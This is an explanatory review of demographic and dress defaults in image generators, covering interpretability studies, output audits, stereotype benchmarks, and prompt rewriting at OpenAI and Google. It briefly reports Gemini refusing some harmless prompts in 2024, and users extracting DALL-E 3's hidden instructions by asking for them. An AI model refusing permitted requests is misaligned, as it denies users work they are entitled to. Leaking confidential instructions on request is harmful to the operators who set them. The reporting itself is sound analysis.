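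Other words in the prompt also change the odds, even if none of them names an attribute. In *Exposing Hidden Biases in Text-to-Image Models via Automated Prompt Search*, Plitsis, Bouritsas and colleagues (2026) had a language model write natural-sounding prompts. Small classifiers used the image model's internal activity to steer the language model towards wording that produced people of one gender. Adding "with intense focus" to a prompt for a scientist raised the share of men from 65 to 95 percent. When the prompt described a doctor with "compassionate eyes", a warm smile and gently folded hands, 85 percent of the images showed a woman.

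In Stable Diffusion 1.5, the prompts that this search found for men produced men in 91 percent of images on average, compared with 53 percent for prompts that people had curated. In a version that other researchers had fine-tuned for balance, the figures were 76 and 49 percent. These are not typical rates, because Plitsis and colleagues were looking for extreme cases, though they threw out prompts that gave the gender away. But the results suggest that details such as the dog in a prompt about a dog walker may affect the gender of the person shown, so an even split on "a photo of a scientist" is weak evidence of an even split on longer prompts.

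### Which layers hold the choice

Zaleska and colleagues wanted to find where in the network an unstated attribute becomes readable. They relied mainly on neutral prompts, such as "a headshot of a person", which left the person's appearance to the model. They added more specific prompts only where the neutral ones gave too few examples of a group, such as old people. Earlier researchers had usually fed a more specific prompt, such as "a photo of a woman", into one layer at a time and watched what changed, which tests how the network handles a stated attribute.

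The researchers generated about 3,000 pictures and recorded the activations, which are the numbers passing through each layer at each step. They averaged these over all positions in the picture. An automatic classifier based on CLIP then labelled the finished pictures, for example as showing a man or a woman. For every layer and step, the researchers fitted a *linear probe*, a simple classifier that tries to predict the label from the activations alone. If a probe predicts gender correctly halfway through generation, that layer already holds information about the gender the finished picture will show, in a form that a straight boundary can separate.

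Probes were clearly more accurate when they read activations just after self-attention layers than just after cross-attention layers. Both kinds worked best near the middle of the network. Accuracy was poor in the earliest steps and did not rise well above guessing until about step 15.

Information can be present in a layer without affecting the picture, so the researchers also used a technique called steering to test whether it did. Each probe defines a direction in the space of activations, for example from "man" towards "woman". The researchers added a multiple of that direction to the activations while the picture was forming and checked whether the mix of people changed.

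They measured that change with *Fairness Discrepancy* (FD), the distance between the people a model produces and a *reference distribution*, the proportions that the researchers want the outputs to match:

FD = ‖*p̄* − *p*‖₂

Here *p̄* lists the reference shares and *p* the shares that a classifier finds in the pictures. The bars mean squaring the difference for each class, adding up the squares and taking the square root. Zero is a perfect match. With two genders and an even reference, a model that draws 90 percent men scores √(0.4² + 0.4²), or about 0.57. With *n* classes and an even reference, the worst possible score is √(1 − 1/*n*), so the three attributes have different ceilings. The scores for Stable Diffusion 1.5 were:

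| Attribute (classes) | Ceiling for an even reference | Unsteered | Steered after cross-attention | Steered after self-attention | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gender (2) | 0.707 | 0.564 | 0.365 | 0.085 | 0.087 |
| Age (3) | 0.816 | 0.752 | 0.612 | 0.273 | 0.133 |
| Race (4) | 0.866 | 0.558 | 0.428 | 0.298 | 0.266 |

The two middle columns of steered scores compare the same blocks of the network, and the last column shows the final method with settings chosen for each attribute. For a single prompt, the gender scores correspond to a shift from roughly 90–10 to 56–44. Age started closest to its maximum score. A score of 0.752 means that about 95 percent of people looked between 20 and 59, if the rest were split evenly between those under 20 and those 60 or over. On a similar assumption, the largest racial group fell from about 73 to 48 percent.

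The steering results support intervening in self-attention layers, but the fine-tuning results are mixed. Retraining selected self-attention layers worked better than retraining cross-attention layers for gender (0.463 against 0.535) but worse for age and race. For age, it left the model slightly further from the reference than before retraining.

Zaleska and colleagues also claim that the network uses different mechanisms for stated and unstated attributes. They trained probes to tell men who appeared after "a photo of a person" from men who appeared after "a photo of a man". The probes were right 62 percent of the time on new pictures, compared with 50 percent for guessing. The figure was 71 percent for women and 89 percent for younger people. But a probe might succeed only because the activations retain a trace of the word "man". Directions learned from prompts that stated the gender also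 steered about as well (0.087) as directions learned from neutral prompts (0.089), and the main gender result matches the run with stated genders on every score. The network therefore seems to produce a man in much the same way whether or not the prompt specifies one.

Some rival methods even out a model's output more effectively than this one, reaching 0.046 for gender, 0.049 for age and 0.175 for race in the researchers' own comparison. This method's main advantage is that the pictures stay closer to the prompt. It also works on newer models. In FLUX, steering ten selected layers toward women raised the share of women from 61 to 98 percent, and steering them toward men raised the share of men from 39 to 95 percent.

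To balance the output, the researchers picked a direction at random for each batch, a set of pictures generated together, with equal odds for every class. When the draw was "adult" or "white", they left the model alone because it mostly produced those anyway. This process doesn't involve working out what the user wanted, so whether a user with her grandfather in mind got an old man would depend on the draw.

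One of their examples is closer to the 1787 prompt. Asked for "a photo of the USA president", the larger model SDXL typically drew Donald Trump, Barack Obama or Joe Biden, so a prompt that names only an office can produce a recognisable person. Something similar may happen with the delegates, since paintings of the signing are well known and their captions probably use similar words to the prompt. A history teacher might be happy with the result, but its accuracy would come from that overlap in wording, and the theatre company that wanted Black women in the same scene would get the same white men.

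### When clothing, hair and colour appear

Linear probes need a short list of labels fixed in advance. A list of two or three classes is crude for gender and age, and would not work for dress. Yamamoto, Yoshida and Shimizu (2026), in *Interpreting Diffusion Model Activations in Natural Language*, avoided this problem by training a language model to read an image model's activations and answer ordinary questions about the picture being generated.

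The researchers ran Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium for 28 steps and trained a separate reader for each of steps 6, 13 and 21, using about 2.5 million question-and-answer pairs. Some questions were about things the prompt had stated. Others were about details it had left open, such as the colour of the letter when the prompt was only "capital letter a". The researchers then tested each reader on 1,000 new generations, with 3,000 questions of each kind, and another language model judged whether the answers matched the finished picture.

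Accuracy on stated details stayed roughly level across the three steps, while accuracy on unstated details generally rose. The placement and presence of objects, the lighting and the viewpoint were largely readable by step 6. Accuracy on clothing and hair, surface textures and colours improved much more between step 6 and step 21, with most of the gain for colour coming before step 13. At step 6, for example, a reader could probably tell where the dog walker would stand but would be less accurate about the coat.

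Adding noise to an image hides fine detail before large shapes, so a model that generates images by removing noise recovers the large shapes first. People seem to fill in an imagined scene in a similar order, with objects and positions first and colour late, although the resemblance may be superficial.

Even at step 6, the reader did better than a vision-language model (a system that answers questions about pictures) that was shown the blurred estimate of the finished image at that step. Some details are therefore in the activations before they are visible in the image. When the researchers gave the reader activations from the wrong picture, its accuracy fell sharply, so it wasn't just guessing trousers because most people wear them.

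These timings show when a detail becomes readable, which may be later than when it is fixed. As Yamamoto and colleagues point out, a wrong answer at step 6 could mean that the network has not yet settled the coat, or that it has and the reader fails to detect it. They trained on one model, without repeat runs, and no people checked the judge. Their timings can't be compared with the results of the probes for gender and age, because the two teams used different models and sampling settings. No experiment here has tested in a single run whether the dog walker's build and gender settle before the pattern on the scarf, though that would be a natural guess.

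The rest of the prompt also determines dress more than it does skin tone. Walking a dog suggests outdoor clothes, and "1787" suggests breeches and a long coat, so the words probably shape some of the dress through the cross-attention layers. "A person walking a dog" gives less indication of skin tone. The same word can also affect several attributes at once, which is why the lipstick in Zaleska and colleagues' example counts as both a detail of styling and a cue to gender.

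### What commercial systems draw by default

Both interpretability studies depend on models whose weights anyone can download, but OpenAI and Google don't publish the inner workings of the image generators in ChatGPT and Gemini. OpenAI described the generator it built into GPT-4o in 2025 as autoregressive, and such a model has no grid of starting noise to follow. A company may also change the user's prompt before the image model receives it. These studies therefore can't explain the products' defaults or be confirmed by them.

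What outsiders can do is count. In January 2026, Balestri gave four neutral prompts to Google's Gemini Flash 2.5 Image, also known as Nano Banana, and OpenAI's GPT Image 1.5. He generated 400 pictures per prompt from each, 3,200 in all, with the word "photorealistic" added to every prompt. Software then estimated the perceived gender, race and age of each person. A *perceived attribute* is what a viewer or classifier reads off a picture, and for an invented person there is nothing else to measure. He also measured skin tone on the Monk scale, which runs from 1 (lightest) to 10 (darkest). Each cell gives GPT Image 1.5 first and Nano Banana second:

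| Prompt | Men (%) | Mean age | Mean Monk skin tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| "a human being" | 99.2 / 13.5 | 33.7 / 24.1 | 3.50 / 4.16 |
| "a person" | 63.7 / 1.0 | 31.2 / 28.1 | 3.52 / 5.14 |
| "an individual" | 92.0 / 10.2 | 32.9 / 25.3 | 3.85 / 4.46 |
| "someone" | 27.5 / 0.5 | 29.0 / 28.5 | 3.42 / 4.49 |

Across all four prompts, Nano Banana drew women 93.7 percent of the time and GPT Image 1.5 drew men 70.6 percent of the time. The software classed 95.9 percent of Nano Banana's people and 96.9 percent of GPT Image 1.5's as white. It classed none of Nano Banana's 1,600 people as Black or Asian. Both systems rarely drew children or old people.

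These figures are hard to reconcile with the idea that the systems were inferring what users want. People who type "someone" don't want a woman 72 percentage points more often than people who type "a human being". A user who switched from one product to the other would get the opposite gender from the same words. The results also only partly fit the argument that "person" tends to mean a white man in the training captions. The race figures are consistent with it, but Nano Banana's gender figures lean female. Balestri suggests that Google may have overcorrected for a male lean, which is possible, but counting outputs can't establish it.

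When a prompt doesn't mention looks, image generators tend to produce faces that people rate as more attractive than real ones. In *Generative AI Produces and Transmits Beauty Bias*, Alvero, Dennison and colleagues (2026) tested 27 systems, 18 of them open-weight, with prompts that never referred to looks. In one part of the study, 550 American adults rated the attractiveness of 1,374 real and generated faces from 1 to 7. The real faces averaged 3.10. All 23 generators with enough rated pictures scored higher, from 0.34 points higher for Stable Diffusion 3 to 2.06 for GPT Image 1.5. Most prompts named a sex, an occupation and a race or nationality, so the results don't give default rates for gender or skin tone.

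An image generator asked for a pharmacist will tend to supply a good-looking one. Alvero and colleagues expect this when developers filter training pictures for visual appeal and then tune their models towards outputs that users like. Comparing releases can't separate these two causes, because too much changes at once. If the explanation is right, the default comes partly from what users prefer. Nano Banana Pro's small excess of 0.37 points suggests that the effect need not be large.

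### When the prompt contradicts the default

A default would matter less if a few extra words always overrode it. In *IMPLICIT-Bench*, Dai, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether extra words do this. They turned each stereotype from two written collections into three prompts for the same scene. One prompt is neutral ("a person sprinting on a track field"), one adds the stereotyped attribute ("a Black person") and one adds the contrasting attribute ("a White person"). From 4,705 candidate scenes, they kept the 1,831 in which the picture that Qwen-Image, an open model, made from the neutral prompt leaned towards the stereotype.

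On those scenes, one automated judge found the stereotype in 52.5 percent of Qwen-Image's neutral pictures and the contrasting attribute in 5.4 percent. A second judge found them in 37.0 and 3.5 percent. The selection of scenes inflates these rates, since only about a third of all candidate scenes leaned towards the stereotype. The results for prompts that specified the attribute are more informative. Qwen-Image followed 72.0 percent of the requests that agreed with the stereotype but only 48.1 percent of those that went against it. For scenes where all three neutral pictures had shown the stereotype, the figures were 97 and 54 percent. In those scenes, 31 percent of the pictures that should have shown the contrasting attribute showed the stereotype instead.

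Qwen-Image, for example, drew a man when asked for "a mover helping with relocation", and still drew a man in every sample when asked for "a woman mover". The gap also grew with the strength of the default in Stable Diffusion 3, which the researchers had not used to choose the scenes.

A theatre company that reimagines history by explicitly asking for Black women signing the Constitution is working against what is probably a very strong default. If the system draws white men instead, it may have encoded the request correctly and still failed to draw it. Dai and colleagues didn't test historical scenes, however, and newer systems may do better.

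The neutral prompts also went to three other systems. On a scale from 0 to 5, where 5 is the most stereotyped, GPT Image 2 averaged 3.49, Stable Diffusion 3 averaged 3.22 and Google's Nano Banana 2 averaged 3.16. But Nano Banana 2 returned no image for 21.2 percent of the requests, mostly ones involving race, religion or professions. Its average covers only the images it returned, so if the missing ones would have been more stereotyped, the score understates how much the model stereotypes.

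### What the counts leave out about age and dress

These studies pay less attention to age than to gender and race, and only 37 of the 1,831 scenes in IMPLICIT-Bench concern it. Yet the skew in age is at least as strong. In Stable Diffusion 1.5, age was the attribute closest to its worst possible score. The neutral prompts produced so few old people that Zaleska and colleagues had to add prompts such as "a person with gray hair" before they could train a probe for old age. This makes the age result weaker evidence of what the model does when a prompt omits age, because mentioning gray hair strongly implies that the person is old.

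Nearly everyone in Balestri's audit was a young adult. The average ages, 31.7 and 26.5, don't show this, because a group of toddlers, parents and pensioners could also average 30. Nearly half of the US population is either under 20 or over 59. For the dog prompt, a default like this is mainly a problem for users who had a child or a grandparent in mind and didn't think to say so. For the delegates, who ranged from 26 to 81, it could produce a room full of thirty-year-olds in correct coats, and a viewer who checked only race and gender would find nothing wrong.

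None of the audits gives a default rate for clothing. Balestri used software to analyze faces. Alvero and colleagues cropped out hair, clothing and background before people rated the pictures, which was sensible for judging faces but removed the evidence about clothing. Yamamoto and colleagues show when clothing becomes readable but don't count which clothes appear. It is therefore unknown how often a model puts a dog walker in a raincoat or dresses the delegates in clothes from the wrong decade.

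Clothes would be difficult to count because there is no agreed short list of categories for them. An outfit has garments, colours, a period and a degree of formality, and the right categories depend on the prompt. For the dog walker, an auditor might sort outfits into sportswear, workwear and so on. For the signing, the auditor might need to distinguish a coat of the 1780s from one of the 1750s, which would require a costume historian. An open-ended reader like the one Yamamoto and colleagues built could describe clothes without a fixed list, but somebody would still have to decide which descriptions count as the same.

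### How the labels can be wrong

Nearly all these numbers come from software that labels images. The gender classifiers had only two labels, so androgynous faces were classed as either men or women. Because age is sorted into bands, a person who looks about 60 can be labeled an adult or an old person depending on the lighting. Accuracy also varies with the face. Balestri cites Buolamwini and Gebru's 2018 audit, in which commercial gender classifiers were nearly perfect on lighter-skinned men but misclassified darker-skinned women more than 30 percent of the time.

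Small classification errors distort the counts of small groups most. If all 1,600 of GPT Image 1.5's people had looked white and the classifier had misread 3 percent of them, it would have labeled 48 as other races. It actually labeled 50 that way, so the true lean toward white people could be stronger than the headline figure.

Nano Banana's skew toward white people may be weaker than the race software suggests. The software classed nearly all the people Nano Banana generated for "a person" as white, but skin measurements put 71 percent of them in the third and fourth of the six types on the Fitzpatrick scale, a medical scale on which a higher type means darker skin. A human viewer might call some of them Latino or Middle Eastern.

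The skin measurements also have a weakness, because make-up and lighting can distort them. Balestri corrected for coloured light, but the women often wore blush and warm make-up, which the software measures as darker skin. He also cites experiments in which lighting, camera and background shifted apparent skin tone by more than one point on the Monk scale, while the two systems differed by about one point or less for three of his four prompts. If Nano Banana's images tend to have warmer light, part of the measured difference in skin tone comes from the lighting. Human annotators also have trouble judging skin colour, as their lower agreement on it in Fraser and colleagues' study showed.

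Using one classifier to find a choice and another to score it helps a little. Zaleska and colleagues labelled their training pictures with a CLIP-based classifier and scored the steered pictures with FairFace. But if both classifiers associate long hair with women, the steering could score well just by lengthening hair.

The two automated judges in IMPLICIT-Bench disagreed mostly about whether an attribute was visible. They gave the same label to 77 percent of the pictures and opposite attributes to only 0.8 percent. One judge labeled 60 percent of the neutral pictures "neither", which largely accounts for its lower default rate. Estimates of how often a picture leaves an attribute open would therefore differ considerably between the two judges.

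Human ratings can reverse a finding based on automated scores. In Alvero and colleagues' audit, the automated scores indicated that Midjourney's faces became less unusually attractive from version 6 to version 8, but by human ratings, their excess attractiveness grew from 0.97 to 1.62 points. The primary automated measure correlated with human ratings at 0.48, just below the minimum of 0.50 that the researchers had set in advance, and they rely on the human ratings for any claim about how attractive people find the faces.

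## Rewriting the prompt before the image is drawn

A company that dislikes its image model's defaults can retrain the model or change the prompts it receives. The second method is called *prompt rewriting*. A language model or a fixed rule expands or alters the user's prompt, and the image model works from the new version, which the user usually doesn't see. For example, "a person walking a dog" might become "a Korean woman in her sixties in a green quilted jacket, walking a beagle beside a canal".

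The longer prompt states the woman's gender, age and dress, and narrows her likely skin tone, before the image model starts. These choices now depend on a program that works with language, rather than mainly on random noise. That program can take account of a date in the prompt or an earlier message, but it can also apply one crude rule to every prompt.

Let *r*(*y* | *x*) be the probability that the rewriter turns the user's prompt *x* into the prompt *y*, and *g*(*i* | *y*) the probability that the image model draws picture *i* from *y*. The user then gets picture *i* with probability

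*p*(*i* | *x*) = Σ *r*(*y* | *x*) × *g*(*i* | *y*)

where the sum runs over every version *y* that the rewriter might write. Suppose the rewriter asks for a woman half the time and a man half the time, and the image model follows 90 percent of the requests for women and all of those for men. Women then appear in 45 percent of the pictures. Rewriting can correct a default only as far as the image model follows the added words, and in the scenes that Dai and colleagues tested, Qwen-Image followed fewer than half of the requests that went against a stereotype.

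A *diversity instruction* is text that asks for people of varied gender or ethnicity. A company can include it in the rewriter's standing instructions or add it directly to the prompt that the image model receives.

### OpenAI's rewriting from 2022 to 2024

In July 2022, OpenAI's *Reducing bias and improving safety in DALL·E 2* announced a technique to make the people in generated images reflect the diversity of the world's population more accurately. It applied to prompts that describe a person without specifying race or gender, such as "firefighter". Read literally, this aim uses the world's population as the reference even when a prompt names a place, so it suits a prompt for a dog walker with no stated location better than one for a firefighter in Oslo.

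The post didn't explain the technique, but users soon found clues. When they asked for a person holding a sign without specifying its text, some signs read "black" or "female", as if those words had been added to the end of the prompt. Tech Policy Press' *Shining a Light on “Shadow Prompting”* also credits researchers Thao Phan and Fabian Offert with finding evidence that DALL-E 2 inserted diversifying words into prompts.

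OpenAI reported that users were 12 times more likely to say the images included people of diverse backgrounds when the technique was on. It gave no starting rate, so the increase could have been from 1 to 12 percent or from 8 to 96 percent. The figure also measures how varied the images looked to users, not whether users wanted variety.

DALL-E 3, released in October 2023, did much more than add a word or two to the prompt. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023) says that the language model GPT-4 talked to the user in ChatGPT and wrote the prompts for the image model, turning vague requests into detailed ones. The same step removed the names of public figures and described branded goods in generic terms. During an early trial, the people in the images tended to be white, young and female, so OpenAI tuned the rewriting to specify more diverse people. UX Magazine's *Lost in DALL-E 3 Translation*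 describes ChatGPT turning a single request into four different prompts, so four dog walkers could differ because their prompts did.

OpenAI calls a prompt "grounded" when it is specific enough, and the system was supposed to rewrite only ungrounded prompts. The company therefore tested both whether the system modified the right prompts and what mix of race and gender it added. A system could do well on one and fail the other, for example by adding a balanced mix of people to a prompt it should have left alone.

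OpenAI compared six configurations on a set of tasks representing its ideal behaviour. The scores, which are meaningful only relative to each other, ranged from 60.8 to 77.1. Having a second language model rework each prompt added 10 to 13 points. OpenAI launched without this second pass because of trade-offs between latency, performance and user experience. The released configuration scored 64.0, the fifth highest of the six.

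Users also extracted the rewriter's instructions by asking for them. The Decoder's *DALL-E 3's system prompt reveals OpenAI's rules for generative image AI* quotes a rule that image descriptions should specify gender and race "in an unbiased way", especially for subjects with traditional biases, such as professions. The model gave different accounts the same text, so it was probably genuine. *ChatGPT image bias* (Popular AI, 2026) recounts a more prescriptive version, which Derek Leben obtained in December 2023 and described in an article with Vincent Conitzer. It required the model to specify each person's gender and ancestry and to give different ancestries "EQUAL probability", but this rule was gone by January 2024.

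Equal probability works tolerably well for the dog walker, since most users would accept any ancestry, but it would almost always get the signing wrong. If a picture showed seven recognisable delegates and a rule picked each one's ancestry independently from five options, all seven would be white in (1/5)⁷ of the pictures, or one in 78,125. There is no evidence that ChatGPT applied its rule to the founders in this way, but a rule of this kind needs an exception for prompts that name a real group.

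### How added details go wrong

In the 2023 card, OpenAI acknowledges that rewriting may change a prompt's meaning, carry its own biases or conflict with a user's preferences. Early versions sometimes added people to scenes that had none, or gave human characteristics to things that weren't human.

Even when a rewriter correctly specifies one person's appearance, it may also change how someone else in the image looks. In one of OpenAI's examples, a woman plays the violin beside a man playing the guitar at a concert. When the prompt described the man as Asian and left the woman's ancestry open, she looked Asian too. Describing him as African had no such effect.

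Popular AI collects user complaints, which show what annoyed people but not how often it happened. In January 2024, a developer using DALL-E 3 asked for a picture of a girl called Kate making pizza with her friends. The rewritten prompt assigned the children Caucasian, Hispanic, South Asian, Black and Middle Eastern identities, and the developer asked whether ethnicity could stay unspecified. The prompt could have left it out, but in a picture with visible faces, the image model's defaults would then have determined the children's looks, and the developer would have had no written description to object to.

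In another complaint, from July 2022, a user making a storyboard found that a character's ethnicity changed from one image to the next. Choosing an ethnicity afresh for each image is reasonable when the images show unrelated people, but a recurring character should look the same throughout. If the user doesn't mention skin tone in a later prompt, they probably want it to stay as it was in the first image.

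In *As Generative Models Improve, People Adapt Their Prompts*, a paper cited by Popular AI, 1,891 participants wrote more than 18,000 prompts to try to reproduce target images. DALL-E 3 did better than DALL-E 2, but automatic rewriting reduced that advantage by 58 percent. This evidence is useful because the researchers knew what each participant wanted, which they usually have to guess. Participants were trying to match a specific picture, so any detail the rewriting invented was very likely to be wrong.

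The same feature limits the result, because studies of mental imagery suggest that many people who ask for a dog walker have no finished picture in mind, and an invented raincoat does them no harm. The 58 percent also covers every kind of added detail, not just people's appearance. A January 2026 revision of the research describes benefits for some tasks and harms for others.

### Gemini in February 2024

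Google added image generation to its Gemini app at the start of February 2024, using the Imagen 2 model. Within three weeks, the feature had become the best-known case of unwanted variety. *Google halts Gemini AI image tool weeks after launch as complaints surge* (Morris, 2024) reports that users began posting examples on Wednesday 21 February. Requests for the US Founding Fathers or a pope had produced images of people of colour. One user claimed that asking for more historical accuracy made the founders less accurate. Another said he had tried and failed to get a picture of a Caucasian man. On Thursday, Google paused the generation of images of people.

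Jack Krawczyk, who led the product, said Google would keep reflecting its global users when a prompt was open-ended, adding that "images of a person walking a dog are universal". He wrote that historical contexts had more nuance. A day after the pause, Raghavan (2024), the senior vice president responsible, drew the same distinction in *Gemini image generation got it wrong. We'll do better*. He wrote that users who ask for football players or a dog walker may want a range of people, but those who ask for "a white veterinarian with a dog", or for people in a particular historical setting, should get exactly that.

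Raghavan gave two causes. Google's tuning for a range of people had "failed to account for cases that should clearly not show a range", and the model had become more cautious than Google intended, refusing some harmless prompts. The first cause fits the pictures of the founders. The second better fits the case of the man who couldn't get a picture of a Caucasian, because he had stated the attribute and left nothing for the system to infer.

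The system failed with the founders because it did not recognise that variety was unwanted. In the earlier notation, the acceptable set *A* for the dog walker's skin tone is nearly all of *V*, so a system that picks at random will almost always satisfy the user. When the user wants an accurate image of the signing, *A* contains only the skin tones of white men, and a random choice usually falls outside it. The system needed to estimate how large *A* was before deciding whether to vary anything.

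The system probably had the historical facts, since a language model of Gemini's quality could have answered a written question about who signed the Constitution. But such knowledge doesn't improve the picture unless some step applies it there, and a rule to vary people's appearance doesn't include that step.

A prompt for "a pope" is harder to interpret than one for the founders, because it names an office rather than an event. Every pope in living memory has been a white man, but at least three early popes had North African origins, and nobody knows what they looked like. A user might also want a fictional pope or a future one. A user who types only "a pope" most likely expects someone who looks like the popes in photographs, though this is less certain than the equivalent guess about the delegates of 1787.

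It is also unclear whether prompt rewriting caused Gemini's fault. Many commentators assumed that Google was adding hidden words about diversity to prompts, but Raghavan wrote only of "tuning", which could mean changing the rewriter's instructions, training the image model further, or both. Any of these could have produced the same pictures.

On 28 August 2024, Google announced that Gemini would again generate images of people, using a newer model, Imagen 3, and starting with paying subscribers who wrote in English. The earlier images came up again in July 2025, when a US executive order on "woke AI" in the federal government cited a model that had changed the race or sex of popes, Founding Fathers and Vikings.

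### What a diversity instruction costs in accuracy

After the Gemini episode, Wan, Wu and colleagues measured how much a diversity instruction reduces the accuracy of historical pictures (*The Factuality Tax of Diversity-Intervened Text-to-Image Generation*, 2024). Their benchmark, DoFaiR, contains 756 cases, 600 about race and 156 about gender. Each case names a historical event and a group of people who took part in it, and lists which racial groups or genders were present and which was the largest.

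GPT-4o proposed the events and participants in response to prompts that varied the period, the culture and the majority group. The researchers then retrieved passages from Wikipedia, and GPT-4o used them to label who had been there. Two volunteer experts checked 130 of the finished cases and judged about 93 percent of the labels correct. That is good for an automated process, but because some labels are wrong, an accurate picture would sometimes lose marks.

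For each case, Wan and colleagues asked DALL-E 3 and Stable Diffusion 2.0 for the faces of representative members of the group. Software called FairFace found the faces and sorted them into seven racial groups and two genders. The most useful of the four measures, *involved demographic accuracy*, is the share of groups that a picture correctly includes or correctly leaves out:

accuracy = (groups rightly present + groups rightly absent) / all possible groups

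A picture of the signing with white, Black and East Asian delegates gets five of the seven racial groups right, or 71 percent. A picture with only Black delegates gets the same score, because it wrongly includes one group and omits another. Most viewers would probably find the second picture less historically accurate.

*Factual diversity divergence* compares how many groups appear with how many should:

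divergence = (groups in the picture − groups in the record) / all possible groups

The mixed picture scores 2/7, or 29 percent, while the picture with only Black delegates scores zero, a perfect result. This measure detects added variety but not the complete replacement of one group by another. The other two measures are accuracy on the largest group and an F1 score, which combines errors of inclusion and omission.

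The researchers then attached one of two diversity instructions. The first asked for people "from diverse racial groups", and the second added the condition "if all individuals can be" a member of the group, irrespective of skin color or race. DALL-E 3's accuracy on which racial groups were present fell from 64.90 percent to 56.63 percent with the first instruction and 56.39 percent with the second. With seven groups, that is a rise from about 2.5 groups wrong per picture to just over 3. Stable Diffusion's accuracy dropped less, from 63.70 percent to 58.56 percent with the first instruction and 60.79 percent with the second.

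Even without a diversity instruction, both models got more than a third of the racial groups wrong, which matters as much as the fall in accuracy. Some of these errors come from FairFace, which has to assign a race to invented faces. OpenAI's rewriting may also have affected DALL-E 3's baseline, since Wan and colleagues used the default settings of OpenAI's API, where the developer with the pizza prompt had got ethnicities he hadn't requested. But Stable Diffusion did about equally badly without OpenAI's rewriter, so rewriting can't be the main explanation.

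Some of the fall comes from the model following its prompt rather than from ignorance of history, since the second instruction strongly encourages it to imagine that anyone could have taken part. The experiment is realistic because the company running an image generator can add such words without telling the user. An image model that receives "delegates signing the US Constitution, from diverse racial groups" can't tell whether the last four words came from the theatre company or from the rewriter. Racially mixed delegates are correct if the user asked for them, but if the system added the words, the user may be a history teacher who will think the model has made a mistake.

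The gender results deserve less weight. DALL-E 3's accuracy fell for gender too, from 78.36 percent to 71.68 and 69.72, but its starting scores match Stable Diffusion's to the second decimal on all four measures, which suggests a copying error.

### Adding facts to the rewrite

As a remedy, Wan and colleagues had a language model consider who had really been present before the image model received the prompt. In one version of this *fact-augmented intervention*, the language model wrote down the facts from its own training. In the other it used passages retrieved from Wikipedia. A simpler comparison had it reason step by step without a separate set of facts. These are DALL-E 3's scores for the racial groups present, with 64.90 percent as the score when no instruction was added:

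| Added to the prompt | First diversity instruction (%) | Second diversity instruction (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The instruction alone | 56.63 | 56.39 |
| With step-by-step reasoning | 64.81 | 62.92 |
| With facts the language model recalled | 66.09 | 60.89 |
| With facts retrieved from Wikipedia | 68.55 | 69.46 |

Reasoning alone recovered most of the lost accuracy, which suggests that the language model already had much of the relevant knowledge and needed a prompt to use it. Compared with reasoning, recalled facts did slightly better with one instruction and slightly worse with the other. Only retrieved facts beat the original score with both instructions, and they still left more than two of the seven groups wrong per picture. Retrieval also had an advantage because the retrieved facts and the answer key both came from Wikipedia.

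Rewriting helps a history teacher who types "delegates signing the US Constitution in 1787". The rewriter adds the historical details she left out: white men between 26 and 81, in 1780s clothing.

Historical facts can also make a picture more varied. Chinese labourers made up most of the workforce that built the Central Pacific Railroad in the 1860s. If an image model draws "railroad workers in the American West" as a crew of white men by default, adding this fact to the prompt would correct the picture. An instruction to show all groups in equal shares would still show too few Chinese workers.

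A rewriter that looks up historical facts would make results worse for the theatre company. Suppose the company described its cast of Black women early in a conversation and now asks for "the delegates signing the Constitution in 1787" for the poster. If the rewriter looks up the event and adds "all white men", the addition is accurate but contradicts the request. Retrieval can establish how the delegates looked, but not whether this user wants them to look that way. DoFaiR can't detect the mistake because it scores every picture against the historical record, so a rewriter that overrode every request to reimagine history would score well.

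Discarding the facts altogether would also be a mistake, since the company may well want breeches, quills and the right room. A better rewriter would settle each attribute separately. It would keep any value the user had given, including earlier in the conversation. For an attribute the user hadn't mentioned, it would use the record if the request seemed to depend on it, and otherwise choose from a reference distribution. Most of the difficulty is in judging whether the request depends on the record. If the company never mentioned its cast, a rewriter that followed these rules correctly would still add white men.

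### From rewriting to the model itself

In March 2025, OpenAI replaced DALL-E 3 in ChatGPT with an image generator built into GPT-4o. A separate rewriter matters less in such a system because the same model reads the conversation and draws the picture. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-4o System Card* (2025), the aim is to fill in unstated details in ways that reflect the context, with a relevant range of possibilities instead of only the most common demographics. OpenAI planned to improve the results by adding more diverse examples to the later stages of training, which would change what the model tends to draw, not the words it receives.

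The addendum compares the two systems on prompts for a single person, such as "a happy person" or "a doctor":

| Result for prompts about one person | DALL-E 3 (%) | GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|
| People who appeared male | 86 | 79 |
| People classed as white | 90 | 67 |
| People with light skin | 90 | 59 |
| Prompts that gave both genders in 20 tries | 35 | 46 |
| Prompts that gave more than one race in 20 tries | 52 | 85 |

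GPT-4o was more varied on every line, although "more than one race in 20 tries" is an easy standard to meet. A model that draws someone outside its usual racial group only 5 percent of the time would meet it for 64 percent of prompts, since 1 − 0.95²⁰ = 0.64. GPT-4o still drew the same gender all 20 times for 54 percent of the prompts.

Men made up 86 percent of the people DALL-E 3 drew, whereas the 2023 card described the people in the model's images before mitigation as disproportionately female. The card's description was based on whatever trial users had asked for, while the later figure came from a chosen set of prompts. Rewriting also changed between the two, so the documents don't show how the rewriter affected the balance of men and women.

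### What is known about current products

OpenAI and Google now publish less about appearance than OpenAI did in 2023 and 2025. OpenAI's *System Card* (2026) for ChatGPT Images 2.0, released in April, describes a thinking mode that reasons about a basic prompt and can search the web before producing the image. That would allow it to use retrieved facts, much as Wan and colleagues did. But the card reports no results on gender, skin tone or historical accuracy, and neither does OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026), from September. Both cards focus on harmful images and on tracing where a picture came from.

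Google's counterpart to thinking mode is in Nano Banana 2, released in February 2026. According to a Google product manager quoted in SiliconANGLE (2026), the model uses information and images from web search to render specific subjects more accurately. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Flash Image* (2026), the model card, lists "historically accurate scenes" among the model's uses but mentions remaining limits in world knowledge and factuality.

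The card's only direct test of whether search improves factual accuracy concerns infographics. The model scored 1,114 with thinking and search and 1,074 without, on a scale based on head-to-head human judgments. If the scale follows the usual Elo formula, the version with search would win about 56 percent of direct comparisons. The test doesn't show how well the model draws the delegates. Google has since released a card for Nano Banana 2.1, so these figures may be out of date for its latest model.

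Some rewriting is still documented. According to Popular AI, one of OpenAI's programming interfaces automatically revises image prompts and returns the new text in a field called "revised_prompt", so a developer can check whether the revision gave the dog walker an ethnicity. Someone who sees only the picture can't tell whether the ethnicity came from an added word or from the image model's default.

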